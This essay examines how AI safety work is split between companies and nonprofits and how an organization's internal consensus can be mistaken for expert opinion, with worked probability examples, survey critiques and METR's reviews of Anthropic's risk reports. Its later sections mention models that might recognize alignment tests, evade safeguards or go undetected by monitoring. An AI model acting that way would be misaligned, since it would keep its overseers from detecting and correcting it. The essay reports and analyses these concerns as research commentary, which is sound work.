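Companies and nonprofits take clearly different approaches only in the bottom two rows. Redwood's researchers and company teams could test many of the same ideas on the same models. If the nonprofits in the middle rows closed and their staff joined company teams, the field would lose independent checks, though perhaps not many distinct research approaches.

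MIRI's disagreement with the companies corresponds to a difference in the work they do, but it is unlike the choice between X-rays and model-building. Careful technical work and a slower pace of development can both be right. If Carlsmith's view of restraint is correct, each makes the other more valuable.

The approaches can also hurt each other, which Kitcher's model doesn't allow for. If safety work at the companies brings dangerous systems closer, everyone has less time. In the ten-researcher case, the seven-three split succeeds 70% of the time. If the work of the seven on the favourite halved the time available to all ten, the split would succeed 46% of the time. That loss is about three times the gain from dividing the work. Whether a varied field helps may therefore depend less on its variety than on how much its larger part speeds up AI.

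### Staff, results and money

Staff move between organizations, as Hubinger, Carlsmith, Greenblatt and Christiano have done. They take their arguments with them and probably keep some of their old colleagues' trust. Hubinger's essay on alignment, for instance, drew comments from both Leike and Redwood's Shlegeris. Well-known researchers, at least, are far less isolated than the groups that split permanently in the models. Less prominent staff may have less contact with other organizations.

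Company staff can read everything that nonprofits publish, but nonprofits can't see most of the companies' unreleased models or internal experiments. Cailin O'Connor's Nautilus article *The Public Cost of Private Science* describes this imbalance between industry and public research in general. She and a co-author, Wu, have argued for some requirement that companies share their research, since much of it builds on publicly funded work. She acknowledged that companies often fund research because they can keep the profits, so a duty to share might lead them to do less of it.

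Safety findings may be easier to share than most industrial research, because a company loses little by revealing that a monitoring method failed. Companies have more reason to withhold techniques that also improve their products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. They also have a security reason to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help someone else evade them.

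It is hard to say whether the companies' resources push the field away from its best split, because nobody seems to have published a count of people or money by approach. The companies employ a minority of the field, between a tenth and just over a quarter depending on the count, but their computing power and access to the newest models let one company researcher run experiments that a nonprofit can't.

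In the ten-researcher case, putting nine people on the favourite and one on the long shot is best only if the favourite has between an 83% and an 88% chance of being right. This suggests that someone who thinks nine-tenths of all safety effort goes into methods for today's models, but gives those methods only a 60% chance of working on superintelligence, has reason to want more effort elsewhere. The range would differ in a larger field, where the number of people in the minority matters more than their share of the field.

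Pay makes a lopsided split more likely. In Kitcher's model, prize-seekers spread out because a crowded approach gave each of them a smaller chance of winning, but a company salary doesn't shrink when more people work on the same problem. A researcher choosing between a well-paid job on a crowded approach and a lower-paid one on a neglected approach has no financial reason to choose the neglected one, even if they would be more useful there. Philanthropic funders can correct this by paying more for neglected work, as long as they don't all agree on what is promising.

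### Mixed teams

In the ten-researcher case, the chance of success is the same whether or not the seven and the three share an office, as long as each group keeps to its own approach. But if all ten work together and the majority gradually wins over the minority, everyone ends up on the favourite and the chance of success falls from 70% to 62%. The three are more likely to persist if they have their own organization. Sorting therefore protects variety best where colleagues influence one another strongly, and adds little where people can disagree with their team and carry on.

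Anthropic shows that people who disagree a good deal can work for the same employer. Hubinger and Leike draw quite different conclusions from similar evidence about Claude, and both publish them. That is encouraging, but both are senior, and a new recruit may find it harder to spend three years on something their manager considers hopeless.

The main argument for mixed teams is that they find errors faster, because some members expect to find them. A pessimist reviewing an optimist's audit will look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and an optimist reviewing a pessimist's alarming demonstration will ask whether the setup forced the model into bad behaviour. Nobody appears to have compared the work of mixed and like-minded safety teams, so how much mixing helps is unknown.

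Teams can also work separately and then compare results. The astronomers who made the first image of a black hole split into four groups, which used different methods and did not share their pictures until all were finished. Because the groups could not copy one another's mistakes, their agreement was stronger evidence. A company and a nonprofit could do the same with a new model by writing down what they expect, auditing the model separately, and comparing results on a date fixed in advance. The nonprofit would need the same access to the model as the company's own team.

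## When is an organization's internal consensus mistaken for expert opinion?

People who work together often agree, and their agreement can be mistaken for the view of the whole field. Insiders make this mistake by counting colleagues, and outsiders by citing one organization as "the experts". Anyone who knows how strongly the organization draws people from one side can roughly correct for this with some arithmetic. Insiders deserve more weight when they have seen evidence that others lack. But when outside reviewers saw some of Anthropic's private evidence in 2026, they found that much of it could support several conclusions.

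### Correcting for who joined

In the invented 40/10 case, organization A employs 50 of the field's 100 researchers. Forty of them put the risk at 10%, and the other ten put it at 50%. An employee who asks colleagues will conclude that 80% of researchers hold low estimates, but the field is evenly split. Forty of the field's 50 researchers with low estimates joined A, a probability of 0.8, but only ten of the 50 with high estimates did, a probability of 0.2.

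The employee can undo the distortion if she knows those two probabilities. The odds of a low estimate among her colleagues are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. A researcher with a low estimate was also four times as likely to join as one with a high estimate, so she divides the first number by the second:

odds in the field = 4 ÷ (0.8/0.2) = 1

Odds of 1 mean that half the field holds low estimates. If 80% of the field did, 94% of A's staff would too, given the same pattern of joining.

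Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 8% and 2% would give the same answer as 80% and 20%. The next table keeps the organization's share of low estimates at 80% and changes the ratio.

| How much likelier low-estimate researchers are to join | Share of the field with low estimates |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 80% |
| Twice | 67% |
| 4 times | 50% |
| 8 times | 33% |
| 16 times | 20% |

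Nobody knows this ratio for a real safety organization. An insider could roughly estimate it by asking where people who turned down a job offer went instead, or where the other graduates of a training programme ended up.

The correction also assumes that people kept their views after joining. Suppose A had recruited evenly from both sides, and six in ten of the worried recruits had then become less worried. Low estimates would still come from 80% of A's researchers, but the mix of people who joined would not explain this, and researchers elsewhere would still be evenly split. Whether A's view then deserves extra weight depends on whether the recruits were persuaded by evidence or wanted to fit in.

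### What fifty colleagues are worth

Asking more colleagues does not solve the problem, because they all share whatever makes the organization unusual. Suppose someone polls *n* people at an organization picked at random, and *ρ* is the share of the field's variance that lies between organizations. The variance of their average answer is *ρ* plus (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, as a fraction of the field's total variance. For *m* researchers picked independently from the whole field it would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

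*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people in each school or household. In the 40/10 case *ρ* is 36%, so 50 colleagues are equivalent to 50/(1 + 49 × 0.36), or about 2.7 independent researchers. This equivalent number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many colleagues answer.

| Share of variance between organizations | 5 colleagues | 50 colleagues | Unlimited colleagues |
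|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.3 | 16.9 | 25 |
| 16% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 36% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 64% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Someone with time for 50 conversations learns more by spreading them across organizations. If differences between organizations account for 36% of the variation in researchers' views, talking to five people at each of ten organizations gives about as much information as talking to 20 independent researchers.

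The real share is uncertain. The 2021 survey put it at 54% after correcting for chance, which would make the opinions of 50 colleagues less informative than those of two independent researchers. Without MIRI, the remaining employers differed no more than chance would produce, so the opinions of 50 colleagues might be nearly as informative as those of 50 independent researchers. An insider who knows only that sorting exists can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

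The formula also measures only what colleagues reveal about the field's average opinion. It doesn't measure how much they know about AI, and a field's average can be wrong.

### Who counted as a safety leader

Outsiders rarely poll an organization themselves. They usually see results already labeled as the views of "experts" or "leaders", which obscures how the sample was formed. The February 2026 survey of summit attendees, whose median estimate was 25%, led to an argument about this.

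One commenter wrote that the organizers had selected attendees heavily for agreement with the circle around effective altruism and two shared research offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He also wrote that such a survey can manufacture agreement when organizers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them essays by prominent members of the same circle, poll them, and then report the results as what leaders think.

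His example was the survey's strongest point of agreement. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, a topic that several widely read memos for the summit had promoted. The survey's organizer accepted that the event was for people focused on existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them and the attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent. This is a reasonable response to the concern about influence, but not to the concern about selection, since attendees from one circle would vote for memos they already agreed with.

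Another commenter listed five groups that fell outside the circle: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic, whose staff he considered more favourable to racing ahead. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The same commenter thought it would be better to check whether the strongest critics from each group had been invited than to count attendees.

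Because some groups are missing, the true average could be higher or lower than the survey's. If the guess of 30% is right and the respondents' mean of 34% holds for that part of the field, then an average of 20% among everyone else would put the whole field at 24%, and an average of 50% would put it at 45%. Including MIRI and Pause AI would raise the figure, while including academics would probably lower it. A third commenter noted that people who expect advanced AI to be far off are unlikely to become AI safety leaders, so the survey probably also understated how much informed people disagree about when it will arrive.

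Similar mistakes occur without a survey. One developer built a search tool over 392 podcast episodes, most of them about AI safety, and reported that estimates of p(doom) ranged from 10% to 99%. Readers objected that people who appear on such podcasts, or use the term at all, tend to have higher estimates than others do. The developer agreed and asked for episodes with guests whose estimates were below 5%.

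A reader of an essay that cited the 2021 survey compared the citation to polling philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, and concluding that most philosophers do. The comparison illustrates the risk well, but it was a little unfair to the essay, which also cited a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in general.

### The AI expectations gap

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) documented agreement inside one company in *The AI expectations gap*. In August 2026 they asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but their expectations differed widely.

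| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say that AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The 91% describes the staff of a single company, including people who aren't researchers, but an outsider could easily report it as the view of AI experts. It also concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether the outcome will be good, so it doesn't directly measure p(doom).

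*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) went further and recommended looking at Anthropic instead of listening to expert predictions, because the company has pushed its own use of AI so far. This makes sense for learning how the company works today, which Anthropic covered in a second report released the same day, but the staff's answers about 2030 are also predictions.

The expert panel run by Murphy and colleagues looks more cautious. In February 2026, its median forecasts of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 ranged from 15% to 23%, depending on the forecasters' profession.

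These results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 91% is the share of staff who expect a discovery, while the panel's figures are probabilities of rapid progress in general. An AI system could make one great discovery and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher, so someone could expect the discovery by 2030 and still think rapid progress unlikely. We would have to ask both groups the same question to see how far apart they are.

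Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in how they think the economy works. Selection would produce the same pattern, since people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company. Asking new recruits the same questions in their first week would help separate the two explanations.

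### When colleagues stop disagreeing aloud

A consensus can look stronger from inside than it is, because colleagues who disagree may leave or say nothing. If half of the ten worried people at A keep quiet, the employee who asks around hears 40 low estimates and five high ones, and thinks 89% of her colleagues hold low estimates. Even if she corrects for optimists being more likely to join A, she will conclude that 67% of the field holds low estimates, when the true share is half.

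A dismissal could also keep staff quiet. Suppose a company fires three safety researchers for mishandling confidential information, and they reply that talking to an outside evaluator was part of their job. Staff who believe them may keep their own doubts to themselves, even if the company's account is accurate. If the three were also more worried than their colleagues, the remaining safety staff would agree slightly more after they left.

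Junior staff may stay silent even when senior staff issue public warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown, but it is safer for a chief scientist to publish an essay than for a junior researcher to tell an outside evaluator that an internal test went badly.

### An outside review that agreed for different reasons

Someone who doubts an internal consensus can check whether outsiders reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. METR has made this check for Anthropic several times. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating applied to models that existed in July, so someone could accept it and still have a high p(doom).

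Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the rating by claiming that the company's models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm without detection, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also claimed that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the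 public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

When two organizations agree that risk is low, their reasons matter more than their agreement. Risk that is low because training and monitoring work could stay low as models improve, but risk that is low because models can't yet do much harm unnoticed will rise as their abilities grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accurately headed his discussion "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A reader who remembered only the second half would think the two organizations agreed and miss the warning about methodology.

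METR's other reviews show a similar pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but disagreed with part of the reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that alignment tests may be weaker than they look because models can recognize them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February 2026 report, found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

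METR's independence has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. One commenter on the 2025 review thought the process had gone well but wondered whether it would hold up under greater risk and pressure. He considered the choice of a biased reviewer a particularly serious danger.

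In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR works from Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if its staff had to meet the legal independence requirements for auditors, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR.

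Constellation is also one of the offices that the critic of the summit survey named. METR's agreement with a company is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a reviewer in a different circle, just as agreement among 50 colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 strangers. But an evaluator captured by Anthropic would hardly have called the company's report far from adequate. Social ties are more likely to produce shared assumptions that neither side thinks to question than capture, and a reviewer from outside the circle is best placed to notice those assumptions.

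### Agreement based on private evidence

Insiders can reply that they agree with each other because they know more. Company staff use models months before release, watch experiments fail, and see how well the monitoring works. If that experience has led them all to the same correct conclusion, discounting their agreement as a product of recruitment would discard the best information available.

The claim that insiders agree because of evidence they have seen at work is strongest when they changed their minds after seeing it. If 80% of recruits had low estimates of risk on their first day, nothing they saw at work can explain the consensus. If recruits were evenly split and 80% have low estimates two years later, the evidence may have persuaded them, but so may their colleagues. Even then, if 50 people read the same internal test result, the strength of that one result should determine how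 much their agreement counts.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had extensive access to non-public material on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the material that Anthropic later removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. Insiders who agree confidently about such a question must be relying partly on something other than the evidence, such as prior beliefs or one another's judgement. The assessment covered the speed of research, not the chance of catastrophe, for which the evidence is even less direct.

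Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals protected information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement in place of the missing evidence.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. One of Cotra's reasons is that outside scientists would suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control over AI, but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Publishing evidence would also let readers judge the evaluators, which partly answers Gyges's objection.

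Cotra adds that researchers at one company learn about the others' safety work mainly from public documents, which are seldom detailed enough. So an Anthropic employee knows much more than an outsider about Anthropic's models, but perhaps little more about Google DeepMind's. Private evidence also concerns existing systems, so it can't settle the dispute between MIRI and the companies about whether today's models reveal how a superintelligence would behave.

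Agreement among insiders deserves a good deal of weight on how current models behave, less on how fast AI will improve, and least on p(doom). It is stronger evidence when it goes against their interests. Employees who own shares and warn of extinction have a financial reason to say the opposite, but they may still agree because the company attracts people who are already worried.

### What to ask when "experts think" something

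A few questions catch most of these errors. The table applies them to the three results above.

| Question | Summit survey | Anthropic staff survey | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the answer? | 59 people at one summit on existential risk | 1,334 employees of one company | Three people at METR |
| What was the question? | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models as of July 2026 |
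| Who was missing? | Many people who think advanced AI is far off, and some of the critics | Everyone at other organizations | Reviewers from other social circles |
| What is a fair summary? | Leaders at one summit gave a median of 25% | Most responding Anthropic staff expect it | METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |

Even if a figure holds up under these questions, the respondents may still disagree. A median of 25% could come from people who all say about 25%, or from answers ranging from 5% to 95%, as they did at the summit. The range therefore matters when deciding how far to rely on the median.

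A safety team's views are also weaker evidence if its members would lose their jobs, shares or friends by disagreeing than if they disagree in public and stay. Hubinger and Leike draw different lessons from the same models at Anthropic, so their views together are more informative than those of two colleagues who agree.

An insider can test their picture of the field without waiting for the next survey. They can write down the views they expect people at three other organizations to hold, then ask one person at each, preferably someone known for disagreeing with the insider's employer. If the answers are surprising, the insider has probably mistaken their colleagues' views for the field's.
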